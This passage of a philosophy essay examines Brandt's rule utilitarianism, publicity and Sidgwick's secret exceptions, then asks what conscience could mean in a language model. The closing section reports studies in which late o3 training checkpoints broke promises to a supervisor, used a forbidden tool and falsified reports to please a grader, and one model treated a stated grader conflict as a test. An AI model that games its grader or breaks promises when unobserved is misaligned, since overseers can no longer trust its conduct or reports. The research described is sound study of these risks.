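| Self-interest | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| The old morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Code 1 is better if he is old-fashioned, but Code 2 is better if he is selfish, since he will then do what the code requires anyway and nobody will notice his reasons. Smith saw no principled way to stipulate within the theory which he is, and considered this a fatal problem for every likely form of rule utilitarianism.

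Under the teaching formulation, we predict what the people who reject a code would be like instead of stipulating it, because they are the pupils whom the teaching fails to convince. In Smith's example, Code 2 has the higher expected value if the chance that such a person is selfish is more than 40 percent, and teachers might have some evidence about that chance. Her problem remains, because it is extremely hard to predict what unconvinced people will do over several generations, and she doubted that anyone could. But every other figure in the comparison is uncertain in the same way, so the problem doesn't seem fatal.

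### Why should the best code to teach settle what is wrong?

In a footnote to his own suggestion, Trianosky questioned why an act should be obligatory just because it is required by the code that would be most useful to promulgate. Perhaps we would have good reason to obey such a code only because obeying it helps to spread it. That reason would not apply to the householder whose promise everyone else has forgotten. Nobody will learn anything from what he does, so if he has to pay the boy, it must be for some other reason.

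The doubt becomes more serious when a code has useful effects on people who don't live up to it. Smith mentions that demanding rules may inspire people to try harder even if they never meet the demands. Suppose a town teaches its children that they must give away half their income, because those who learn this usually give a tenth, while those who learn to give a tenth usually give almost nothing. A woman in the town who gives a fifth gives twice as much as the teachers hoped for, yet she acts wrongly by the teaching formulation. A parent who wants a teenager home by eleven may sensibly say ten, but it would be odd to conclude that arriving at half past ten is really wrong.

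Defenders can answer that the woman's guilt counts against teaching the code, so such codes will rank highest less often than one might expect. They could also say that she has fallen short of a standard worth setting. I would find the second answer more convincing if the teachers had chosen the standard for its own merits. They chose it for its effect on people who would ignore most of it, and it is hard to see how that makes it her duty. An acceptance theory handles this case better, since it judges the code by what would happen if people actually had the motive to give half. Neither the teaching version nor the acceptance version explains why the highest-ranked code has authority over someone who has never accepted it.

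### The most useful conscience for one person

We could bring the standard closer to the person being judged by asking about her own conscience instead of her society's. Robert Adams (1976) considers a theory of this kind in *Motive Utilitarianism*. He first argues that the most useful motives will sometimes lead people to do less useful things. In his example, Jack, an art lover, visits the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He is so absorbed that he stays all day, looking even at carvings he doesn't much enjoy, then misses his dinner and drives for hours in the dark. He would have been happier if he had left sooner, but a man who cared enough about efficiency to leave on time would probably have enjoyed the whole visit less.

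Conscience is partly a motive too, so Adams asks which kind would be most useful. A conscience that objected to every small loss of welfare would spoil innocent pleasures like Jack's. He therefore suggests that people have a duty to do an act if and only if "the most useful kind of conscience we could have" would demand it, a view he calls conscience utilitarianism. On this view, Jack did nothing wrong by staying, but shoplifting from a dime store is wrong even when it does hardly any harm, because a useful conscience would object to it.

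This sounds much like Brandt, and Adams thought the two views might require roughly the same acts. But they require different acts if "we" means each person separately. One example is the town whose best rule made an exception for promises obtained by lies, but not for secret breaches that would do slightly more good.

Nora, who lives in the town, hardly ever deceives herself and never talks about her affairs. About once a year, she could do 1 unit more good by secretly breaking a promise. If her conscience included the second exception, her rare mistakes would reduce that gain by 0.2 units a year and the effort of acquiring the exception would reduce it by another 0.3, so she would do 0.5 units more good a year than without it. Her brother Paul, once he allows himself any exception, soon decides that everyone he owes money to has lied to him. The most useful conscience for him would therefore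 have no exceptions, not even for lies.

Brandt would hold them both to the town's code. Nora must keep her secret promises, and Paul may break a promise that a swindler tricked him into making. If we instead judge each of them by the conscience that would be most useful for that person, Nora may break her promises and Paul has a duty to pay the swindler. That seems wrong about Paul. He may be wise to pay, as a recovering alcoholic is wise to refuse a glass of wine, but he doesn't owe the swindler anything. Judging this way also creates a problem for anyone who deals with Nora, because what she owes them depends on facts about her character that they can't check. Some rule consequentialists still let codes vary between small groups or even individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

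Adams saw difficulties with judging motives one person at a time, because a general's bloodthirstiness may occasionally do more good than kindness would, and we still think it the worse motive. But he also found it hard to state a test for kinds of motive in general. If we consider what would happen if everyone had the same motive all the time, we overlook the benefits of people having different motives. If we average a motive's results over occasions, we have to decide how to describe the motive. A woman's wish to protect Henry Franklin might be described as a wish to protect her husband, the head of her government, or a man who has betrayed the public trust, and these kinds of wish have very different average results.

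Another difference is that Nora's most useful conscience has to suit her neighbors as they are now, while Brandt's code has to suit a society in which most adults share it. Smith describes three factories on a river that stays healthy if at most one of them discharges its waste and the others pay to burn theirs. If two owners are already discharging, the third does no good by burning hers, so her most useful conscience would let her discharge too. But a simple rule against discharging would do more good if all three owners had it.

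Rule utilitarians usually try to avoid pointless sacrifices by making the rule conditional. Here, the rule would be that an owner should burn her waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise discharge it. Smith shows that all three could follow this rule and still pollute the river. If they all discharge, each is complying, because the other two are discharging. They are also all complying if two burn and one discharges, and then the river is healthy. So we can't predict the rule's effects just from knowing that everyone accepts it. A teaching theorist could estimate how often each pattern would occur, and might well conclude that the simple rule is the better one to teach. Brandt had rejected exceptions for people whose contribution isn't needed, because he thought most people would too easily believe that enough others were contributing.

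Adams separates his theory from any view that ranks motives by the results of encouraging them in moral education, because such a view evaluates systems of education rather than motives. In his example, Martha is a scrupulous utilitarian who knows she would do more good if she had stronger interests of her own. She tries hard to develop them but fails, while her friend Mary has always had them. Mary therefore has better motives, even though Martha has made all the right efforts. A theory that ranks motives by the results of teaching them is likewise ranking efforts, and the best effort can still leave many people with poor motives if every alternative would leave them with worse ones.

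### When a person's conscience disagrees with the ideal code

Under all these theories, people can act wrongly by doing what their own consciences require. Suppose Edmund grew up in a landowning family that taught him to humiliate any laborer who came to the front door. He has an intrinsic motive to do it, feels guilty when he lets someone off, and thinks less of relatives who are lenient. The optimal code for his society forbids humiliating people. By Brandt's criterion, Edmund acts wrongly when he follows his conscience and rightly when he resists it, though resisting it will make him feel guilty. He may reasonably ask why he should care about a code that neither he nor anyone he knows has ever had.

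Brandt's answer was that Edmund would support that code himself if he went through cognitive psychotherapy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandt imagined people who knew fully how each code would affect everyone, had normal concern for themselves and others, and had roughly equal bargaining power when they chose. Edmund might learn that laborers feel humiliation as keenly as he does, and that the neighboring estates have let them use the front door for years without disorder. If his attitude depended on believing otherwise, it would weaken. The criticism of him would then be based on what he himself would want if he weren't mistaken.

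Adrian Piper objects that information contributes very little to this argument. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she argues that Brandt first limits the choice to people with rational desires and then to people whose rational desires are benevolent. The second limit makes the result "a foregone conclusion", as in her charge of tautology. She thinks this leaves him with a dilemma. If he assumes nothing about what people care about, he can't derive a moral code, and if he assumes benevolence, he has nothing to say to people who lack it.

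We can test her objection by giving Edmund a cousin, Clara, who knows everything he knows and has thought about it just as vividly. Clara doesn't care how laborers feel, and she knows she will never be one. Edmund now supports the code that forbids humiliation, while Clara supports the old one, which keeps her comfortable. They have the same information, so the difference must come from what they care about.

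Brandt thought that people like Clara would be uncommon. He argued that sympathy survives reflection because it appears so early in life that it resists extinction. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper answers that whether it survives is a contingent fact about each person. If reflection would destroy someone's benevolence, then benevolence isn't rational for that person, and for all Brandt has shown, this could happen to many people. Someone who learned enough about human history, for example, might stop thinking that people deserve to be happy. Piper also notices that Brandt shifts between sympathy, which is a feeling such as distress at another person's pain, and benevolence, which is a desire to make others as happy as possible. Edmund could hate to see a laborer cry without wanting to maximize the happiness of everyone in the country.

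Self-interest might lead Clara to support the core of morality, as Brandt hoped, but not necessarily the rest. As Piper points out in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, wanting a society in which people return favors is different from wanting one that maximizes happiness. When one person's gain is another's loss, Clara will want the gain for herself. She wouldn't get her way if she and the laborers had equal bargaining power, since they would never agree to the old code. But equal bargaining power is a requirement of fairness, and nothing in the facts gives Clara a reason to bargain with the laborers as equals when she doesn't have to.

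Piper thinks Brandt could have used cognitive psychotherapy differently. Brandt held that a desire is rational because it survives exposure to the facts, whatever the reason it survives. He could have said instead that some desires survive because people who see the facts clearly recognize that those desires are rational. Clara would then be failing to see something, not just wanting something else. But Brandt would have had to explain how people recognize this, and it is hard to see how he could have done so without relying on the kind of moral insight he distrusted.

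Her objection succeeds against the claim that information alone selects the welfare-maximizing code. Brandt can still use information to remove the parts of a conscience that depend on mistakes. This gives Edmund a reason to change if he learned his contempt from false beliefs and already has some concern for the people he humiliates. If his family instilled the contempt so early and so thoroughly that no facts would shift it, Brandt can give him no more reason to change than he can give Clara. Both would still be acting wrongly by Brandt's criterion, and their neighbors would still have good reason to teach their children something better.

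## Why a code taught to everyone is a public code

Edmund's neighbors couldn't teach their children not to humiliate laborers without Edmund finding out. The children would object when he shouted at a man on his front steps, and they would expect him to know why. Any code that a society teaches to everyone seems to be public in a similar way.

Philosophers call the demand that moral rules be openly taught and generally known the publicity condition, and most of them now associate it with John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Brandt among the rule consequentialists who championed it, citing two passages in his 1992 collection, one of them from the 1988 paper. His definition of a moral code also supplies most of an argument for it:

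1. A society has a moral code only if most of its adults share certain motives, guilt and disapproval.
2. Adults instil these in each generation by openly teaching, praising and blaming.
3. Disapproval improves people's conduct only if they could have known the standard they broke.
4. So a moral code that works must be generally known in the society that has it.

Brandt needs an argument like this because he can't simply insist on publicity. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, objects that doing so begs the question against consequentialists. A consequentialist will want to judge the teaching of a moral theory by its results, like any other act. The argument above mostly avoids this objection because its premises are about how people acquire and use a conscience. But if those premises have exceptions, some secrecy may be acceptable.

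### Rules, reasons and other people's consciences

In the town where 940 of the 1,000 adults have a conscience about promises, several things could be public:

- the rules, such as "keep your promises"
- the reasons for having them, such as the harm that broken promises do
- the fact that other people hold them

People can know a rule without knowing the reason for it, as a small child may. They can also know a rule without knowing whether anyone cares about it, as a newcomer may after reading it on a church wall. Rawls pointed out, in a passage that Eggleston quotes, that everyone might understand and follow a principle "and yet this fact not be widely known".

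In *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, Piper (1978) imagines a society in which everyone tries to do the most good, but benevolence is so ingrained that nobody mentions it. Their actions fit together smoothly, so they seldom have to explain themselves. None of them can tell whether the others are utilitarians or just follow ordinary rules very efficiently.

It is hard to see how a society could teach everyone a code without their learning that others hold it too. Someone would have to stop a child who kept taking more than her share, and she would learn from this what the adults cared about. If her father, her teacher and the bus driver all scolded her for it, she would learn that all three cared. Greenspan argues that a social prohibition exists because enough members of the group tend to blame people who violate it, even if some never do. People who grow up around such blame will usually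 know both the rule and roughly how many others hold it.

People can still misjudge how many others share an attitude, because some disapprove silently and a few loud people can make a rare attitude look common. The argument therefore supports the claim that the rules are public more strongly than the claim that people know who holds them.

Teaching a code to everyone doesn't require making the reasons for it public. Suppose a town's founders worked out that a strict rule about promises would make people happier, but told everyone that God punishes promise-breakers. Their descendants could have all the motives, guilt and disapproval that make up the code. They would also believe that these attitudes were justified, as Brandt required in 1979, but for a reason the founders made up.

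### What people gain by knowing about each other

Brandt also wanted people to know about each other's consciences because assurance depends on it. Suppose a boy values his pay for mowing a lawn at 10 units and the effort at 6, and 90 percent of householders would pay him even if they could cheat unseen. If he knows this, he expects to gain (0.9 × 10) − 6 = 3 units, and he mows. If he thinks only half of them would pay, he expects to lose a unit, so he stays at home and misses the gain, even though the householders' consciences are the same.

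People who have to rely on each other need to know still more. Suppose two farmers, Anna and Ben, promise to meet on Saturday to mend a wall that neither can lift alone. Both are reliable, and Anna knows that Ben is. But she has heard that Ben thinks she is careless, so she expects him to stay at home rather than waste his day, and she stays at home too. To avoid this, they need what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Each must know that both are reliable, know that the other knows this, and so on. An openly taught code comes close to providing it, because everyone remembers learning the rule alongside everyone else.

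Publicity also affects people with no conscience about promises. Some of the 60 such adults in the town will keep their word only because they know how their neighbors would react. If the other 940 kept their disapproval to themselves, it would not deter anybody.

These benefits belong in Brandt's comparison of codes, so people who concealed their moral attitudes from each other would lose part of what makes a code worth teaching. This loss counts against concealment but doesn't prove that it can't happen.

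### Can people learn a rule that nobody has stated?

Brandt's psychology raises a doubt about the premise that adults teach a code openly. If aversions come from conditioning, a child can acquire one without hearing a rule. Suppose a school board wants to keep children out of a disused quarry without mentioning it. The board buys storybooks in which anyone who enters a quarry breaks a leg, and has somebody spread manure beside the real one before every class walk. The children grow up disliking quarries without knowing why.

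So far this is a plain aversion, like disliking the smell of fish. But once they feel guilty about going into the quarry and object when others go, anyone can work out the rule from what they object to. Native speakers know the grammar of their language in a similar way, even if nobody has stated it to them. The town would then have a public rule without open teaching, though the board could keep its own role secret.

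Ordinary moral teaching includes some explanation, but less than a lecture. Greenspan notes that much of it starts with commands, when a parent says "Don't!" and looks angry. She thinks children learn the emotion, the rule and the meaning of "wrong" more or less together. A parent can begin without giving any reason, but if explaining works better than punishing, as the studies of families suggest, a society that avoided explanations would also find its code harder to teach.

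Another problem with the premise about disapproval is that people often disapprove of someone without asking whether he could have known better. Worshippers may be indignant at a tourist who wears shoes into their temple, even if no one has told him to take them off. The feeling of disapproval therefore doesn't depend on what the offender knows, but its usefulness does, because the tourist couldn't have avoided a mistake he didn't know was one. On Brandt's theory of excuses, he isn't to blame. If nobody could find out what a rule required, everyone who broke it would have the same excuse, and blaming them would do no good.

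But the argument from disapproval applies only to the people whom a rule governs. The members of a guild can blame each other for breaking a rule that their customers have never heard of. Even if the customers have a great deal at stake, the argument gives the guild no reason to tell them about the rule. That reason has to come from assurance, since the customers need to rely on the guild.

The conclusion is also weaker than some versions of the publicity condition. Eggleston considers a ban on any theory that could in any circumstances require everyone to stop believing it. He argues that nearly every moral theory would violate this ban. Suppose a code requires people to prevent disasters, and one day someone can prevent a disaster only by doing something that will cause everyone to give up the code. The code then requires its own abolition. Eggleston builds a similar case for Kant's theory,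 in which someone can avoid telling a lie only by causing everyone to give up the theory. He admits that his cases are far-fetched, but they show that an absolute ban is too strict. Brandt's argument requires only that people generally know a code while they have it.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defense of secrecy in *Methods of Ethics*. He began with exceptions that need no secrecy. A utilitarian might think it right to lie when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. If people come to distrust all answers to that question, this helps protect the ballot's secrecy. The utilitarian can therefore openly recommend the exception to everyone, and it amounts to a new and more detailed rule.

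Other acts do good only as long as few people do them. Sidgwick's example is celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, a utilitarian would consider the result a catastrophe, but a society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry whether or not they think they ought to.

Lying is different, because much of what holds people back is the belief that it is wrong. Sidgwick thought that if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like, the feeling against lying would "decay and vanish". A utilitarian might therefore conclude that a few people should lie when it does good, while nearly everyone goes on believing that they shouldn't. Sidgwick thought such cases must be rare. He took more seriously exceptions for people of unusual intellect or character, or for unusual circumstances. These exceptions might suit a community of enlightened utilitarians but would do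 harm in the actual one.

Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something in secret, or recommend it privately, when doing or recommending it openly would be wrong. It may also be right to teach some people something that would be wrong to teach others. Since this doctrine would do harm if it became widely known, utilitarians should keep it secret too. Sidgwick called these conclusions paradoxical and admitted that ordinary people reject the idea of an esoteric morality. He even thought there were good utilitarian reasons for them to reject it. Encouraging people to hide their wrongdoing would be unwise because others can't disapprove of what they don't know about, and people who conceal things tend to become less truthful in general.

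Piper shows that a utilitarian of this kind would have to hide his convictions as well as his acts, or avoid the sort of friendship in which people learn each other's convictions. If his friends know that he breaks rules whenever breaking them does more good, they can predict when he will do so, and his exceptions are no longer secret. Piper also finds it hard to see how people would bring about the society Sidgwick hoped for, in which everyone is an enlightened utilitarian, if those who know the doctrine must always keep it to themselves.

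In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that consequentialists should accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They think this helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even though we disapprove of some of its implications. Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He wants moral rules that people can teach to children and use to justify their conduct to others. He points out that on their view, others might be right to blame and even punish someone for doing what was best. The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests, since Hooker reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

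Course notes from Pomona College quote Singer's reply to the objection that a very demanding duty to help the poor would bring morality into disrepute. If it would, Singer says, we should advocate a less demanding duty, but this wouldn't change how much we ought to give. Brandt would disagree, because on his view, if the best code requires people to give a tenth of their income, they have no stricter duty that only experts know about.

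Brandt can also say that a secret exception could never be part of a society's moral code, because most of its adults wouldn't share it. But this does little to answer Sidgwick. Baier had similarly called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms. Eggleston quotes Samuel Scheffler's reply that a consequentialist could give up the word "morality" and ask the same question about whatever should replace it. Sidgwick could likewise grant that a secret exception isn't part of the town's code, then ask whether the town would be better off with a public code for most people and something else for a few. Brandt has to answer by comparing the results.

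### "Government House" utilitarianism

Critics often complain that Sidgwick divides people into those who know the truth about morality and those they manage. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor, meaning an arrangement in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. They noted that some utilitarians had recommended such arrangements or taken part in them, but thought that few utilitarians would now welcome them and that nobody else had good reason to.

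Sen and Williams were directly criticizing R. M. Hare, who separated two levels of moral thinking. At one level, people follow simple principles that they learned as children and feel great reluctance to break. The other level is utilitarian reasoning about which principles people should have. Sen and Williams asked who is supposed to do this reasoning. If the same person does it at a quieter moment, he may lose his horror of lying by repeatedly reminding himself that it is just a useful device. If philosophers do it while everyone else simply obeys the principles, the result is Government House utilitarianism.

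Brandt's theory also has two levels. He kept the rule utilitarian principle out of the code itself, so people can have the best code without knowing the theory that selects it. The founders who invented a God to punish promise-breakers could be practicing Government House utilitarianism, in which an elite keeps the theory from everyone else, and Brandt's definition of a code would allow this.

Brandt has a partial answer. Sidgwick's experts know of exceptions that other people don't, and this knowledge permits them to do things that others may not. In Brandt's theory, someone who understands why a rule is best has no more permission to break it than anybody else. The founders would have to keep their own promises, including those they would rather secretly break for the greater good. They would lose the privilege that Government House morality gives its experts, but they would still be deceiving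 everyone else.

Brandt can also appeal to the fully informed people he imagined choosing a code, since an elite couldn't impose one on them by keeping them ignorant. But these choosers are hypothetical, and they might even support a code that they knew society would teach with false reasons, as someone might ask a hypnotist to make him believe that cigarettes taste of soap. The test shows that there are reasons people could accept if they heard them, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them those reasons.

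The better objection to hidden reasons is that they make a code fragile. If the townspeople keep their promises only because they fear God, those who lose their faith may also lose their aversion to breaking promises. People who know what broken promises do to others have a motive that can survive losing faith. Piper observes that we often manage what young children see and hear, and rightly justify this by the independence it will give them as adults. The founders can't use that justification, because they never intend the townspeople to outgrow the story. Still, a false reason that everyone believes for centuries might do very little harm, so Brandt's objection to the founders will be weaker than most people's.

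### A doctor's secret permission to lie

Medicine is a likely place to find a useful secret. Suppose the town has 20 doctors, and its code requires them to tell patients the truth. Each year, a comforting lie would do 4 units of good for each of 50 patients. Someone proposes allowing doctors to lie in these cases.

If the town adopts the exception openly, patients will be somewhat suspicious of any good news. The lies will then do only 2 units of good each, and 1,000 healthy patients will each lose 0.3 units of comfort when truthfully told they are well. Some doctors will also misuse the permission, for example to cover up their own mistakes, and each such lie does 4 units of harm. Nurses and families know what the exception covers and can blame a doctor who goes beyond it, so doctors tell only 10 of these harmful lies a year.

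If the doctors instead teach each other the exception in secret, the useful lies work fully. But nobody outside the profession can object to misuse, and colleagues who notice a lie assume it was permitted, so there are 30 bad lies a year instead of 10. If the secret gets out, patients will feel that the whole profession has deceived them, and the loss of trust over the following years comes to 1,500 units.

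| Arrangement | Good from useful lies | Harm from misuse | Lost trust | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open exception | 100 | −40 | −300 | −240 |
| Secret exception, kept | 200 | −120 | 0 | 80 |
| Secret exception, leaked | 200 | −120 | −1,500 | −1,420 |

Without shared blame, there are 20 more bad lies a year, which do 80 units of harm even if the secret never gets out. If a doctor is caught, the town will blame her even if she lied for a good reason, and her colleagues can't defend her without revealing the exception. Sidgwick accepted that one person might be right to act while others were right to blame him for it. Brandt can't describe her situation that way, because he uses the same code to decide what is wrong and what deserves guilt.

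With these figures, the secret exception is worth having only if the chance of a leak is below about 5 percent a year. If each of the twenty people who have to keep the secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 18 percent, and the expected total is about −193. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is 87 percent. But if the doctors are ten times as discreet, the yearly chance falls to 2 percent and the expected total is about 50. An unusually disciplined profession could therefore do better with the secret exception than with either of the other arrangements.

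An open arrangement may do better still. Doctors could ask people in advance whether they would want to hear bad news. If 30 of the 50 patients had asked not to hear it, and silence did each of them as much good as a lie, the town would gain 120 units without any deception. Doctors would have to say equally little to healthy patients who had made the same request, or their silence would reveal the bad news. Sidgwick thought that when a profession relaxes a moral rule, an enlightened utilitarian should usually either defend the relaxation openly or try to get the ordinary rule enforced. He expected enforcement to be right more often, because professions mostly relax rules for their members' convenience.

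Secrecy is close to impossible for the rules that most of a society shares. A small group, such as doctors, can have a secret exception, but the case against it is that it usually does too much harm. The harm depends heavily on the need to teach the exception, because each new doctor has to learn it from someone and becomes another person who might reveal or abuse it.

Sidgwick has a stronger case with a single doctor who, like Nora, has good judgment and never tells anyone. She might do 10 units of good a year by lying to patients. If she had a 1 percent chance of being found out, and discovery would do 300 units of harm, her lies would still do 7 units more good than harm on average. Sidgwick would have to say that she may be acting rightly. Brandt would hold her to the town's code, as he would Nora, and would consider her lies just as wrong if she announced them.

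## What could count as conscience in a language model

Brandt thought of a moral code as something adults instill in children. Companies that build language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now try to instill something similar in their models. They want a model to tell the truth and refuse to help with serious harm, even when nobody is checking. Brandt defines a conscience mostly by what it does, so something in a model might serve the functions of motive, guilt and disapproval, even though a model is very unlike a child.

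### How developers train a model

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides the process into three stages:

- In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. An algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to make the words that actually came next more likely.
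- In supervised fine-tuning, developers do the same with examples of the answers they want, including worked-out reasoning.
- In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that tests whether some code works, or another model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

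Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than pre-training and covers about a million practice environments. It is the training stage that most resembles the conditioning in Brandt's psychology, but the resemblance is limited because a high score only changes the weights, and we need not assume that the model enjoys it.

Some developers also write a constitution, a statement of how their model should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published one in May 2023 that drew on sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* emphasizes that a constitution is an input to training. A program picks principles from it while generating training examples, so the document doesn't describe how the model ends up behaving. It doesn't show that the model has acquired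 a motive, just as the congregation's creed about strangers doesn't show that its members have.

Evidence of conscience in a language model has to come from what the model does and from what changes when researchers interfere with it. Fluency about morality isn't enough. Pre-training exposes a model to a vast amount of moral argument, and most current models can state a society's rules, apply them to new cases and explain why they exist. The psychopath whom Brandt's definition excludes could do the same. When these researchers write that a model "believes" or "prefers" something, they usually mean that it has an internal state that affects its behavior, and they aren't claiming that it experiences anything.

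### Does good conduct survive a change in rewards?

If a shopkeeper is honest only because an inspector visits, he has no conscience about cheating, and we would find this out if the inspector stopped coming. A model's nearest equivalent to the inspector is the grader. If a model keeps promises only because it has learned that graders reward this, we would expect it to start breaking them once it learns that graders reward something else.

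Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions were saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable way to change its beliefs, because capable models distrust such claims. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a later model, GPT-5.5, that treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

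They therefore trained two copies of each model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers to change their beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy explicitly promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then got a programming task that it could finish only with that tool.

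The bottom two rows of this table give the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise. The other rows show what we would expect from a model with a single aim.

| Model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps promises for their own sake | low | low |
| Tries to please its developer | low | high |
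| Tries to please its grader | high | low |
| Early version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Late version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The late version behaved much like a model that tries to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues measure this with the "grader gap", which is how much more often a model takes an action when it believes the grader favors the action and another authority opposes it than when it believes the reverse. The gap for breaking the promise rose from 16 points early in training (40 − 24) to 78 points late in training (87 − 9). The late version's reasoning often made the choice explicit. The gap also grew in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

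The 9 percent matters as much as the 87 percent. Someone who saw only the copy that believed graders reward honesty would have seen it keep its word more than nine times out of ten, and might have credited it with a conscience. By Brandt's definition it had at most a weak one, since the promise mattered so little when the reward favored breaking it. A model that behaved well only to please its developer wouldn't meet the definition either, just as Sam wouldn't if he had stopped hitting other children only because his mother disapproved.

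Both copies had been trained on documents about honesty and about finishing tasks, so a difference between them can't come just from one having seen more text about honesty. The researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three models, one to flatter a user, one a grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time. For a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap on a question of programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

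These results show that training a model only to succeed at tasks can leave it with a motive to please its grader that overrides its promises. They don't show what o3 was like when the public used it, because the versions in the experiment had no safety training. Safety training might replace the motive to please. But it often relies on graders too, so it might instead teach the model that graders like honesty, which would produce the same good behavior as long as the model believed this.

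### Why training might favor pleasing the grader

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model goes through 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. If the rounds cover ten kinds of task, training reinforces a habit that helps with only one kind, such as never tampering with the tests in a programming exercise, about 1,000 times. If they cover a thousand kinds, it reinforces that habit only about ten times. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, so all 10,000 rounds can reinforce it in either case. In the paper's toy mathematical model, more diverse training can make this strategy dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. Sam could similarly learn a separate aversion to each thing his mother minds, or he could learn to tell from her face whether she approves.

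The toy model shows how variety could have this effect, but not how much of the change in o3 came from variety. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and several colleagues present a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. If it works well, developers could find out why a model is learning to please its grader and change the part of the training responsible.

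Developers can also try to reward good motives more directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to encourage truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They wanted to know whether the good behavior would spread beyond the training situations, as Sam's unease about hitting spread to biting and pushing. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report that OpenAI found broad improvements on tests of alignment, or how well a model's behavior fits what its developers and users intend.

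Samyani and Jozdien then tried to reproduce the result with an openly available model, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained it for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved in fields left out of the training and on separate alignment tests, and it became more resistant to instructions to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker in two other models, perhaps because the training examples weren't good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

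So training can make good behavior spread, at least in some models. We would expect this if the model had acquired honest motives, but also if it had become better at recognizing what graders of alignment tests reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do very well on such tests. Giving GPT-OSS-20B their invented documents before and after the training for good traits would help distinguish these explanations. If honesty had become a motive in Brandt's sense, the model's behavior should depend less on what graders reward after the training than before it.

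### Changing the role or pushing back

A person's conscience normally stays the same when he changes roles. An honest actor who plays a swindler doesn't steal from the cast. Developers and users can tell a model to adopt a persona, a character with a given background and outlook, so we can ask how much of its morality changes with the persona.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 personas, and answered every question ten times in each role. The researchers calculated two things:

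- Robustness is high if a model gives nearly the same answer each time it answers a question in the same role. It equals 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers.
- Susceptibility is high if a model's average answers differ a lot between roles. It equals the standard deviation of those averages across the 100 personas, averaged over the questions.

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 108, which means its repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 of a point. The least robust models scored about 3.3, so their answers typically varied by about 0.3 of a point. Susceptibility scores differed much less. The highest, about 1.04, was 1.6 times the lowest.

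Susceptibility, which measures how far roles shift a model's moral answers, is a better measure of firmness of conscience than robustness, because an actor who always played the villain in exactly the same way would also score high on robustness. Roles shifted every model's answers by roughly two-thirds of a point to a full point on a five-point scale. Costa and colleagues think robustness comes mainly from the training after pre-training, because models from the same company had similar scores. That is plausible, though companies also differ in how they do pre-training.

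Even large shifts don't show that a model lacks a conscience, since the researchers had asked for answers in character. A model that gave a medieval inquisitor the opinions of a modern liberal would be playing the part badly. A better test would give the role real consequences. For example, researchers could ask a model playing a swindler to write a letter that the user plainly means to send to their own grandmother. The improvement Samyani and Jozdien found with harmful characters is better evidence in this respect, because it concerns whether good behavior lasts when the instructions push against it.

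Pressure from other people is another test. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then added a remark that experts or most people favored one of the answers, without giving a reason. The remark sometimes supported the answer that the benchmark counts as right and sometimes the other one. The study covered 972,000 responses. This table shows how often, in percent, the models changed their answers under the strongest remarks.

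| | Facts: gave up a right answer | Facts: corrected a wrong answer | Morals: gave up a right answer | Morals: corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 31.8 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
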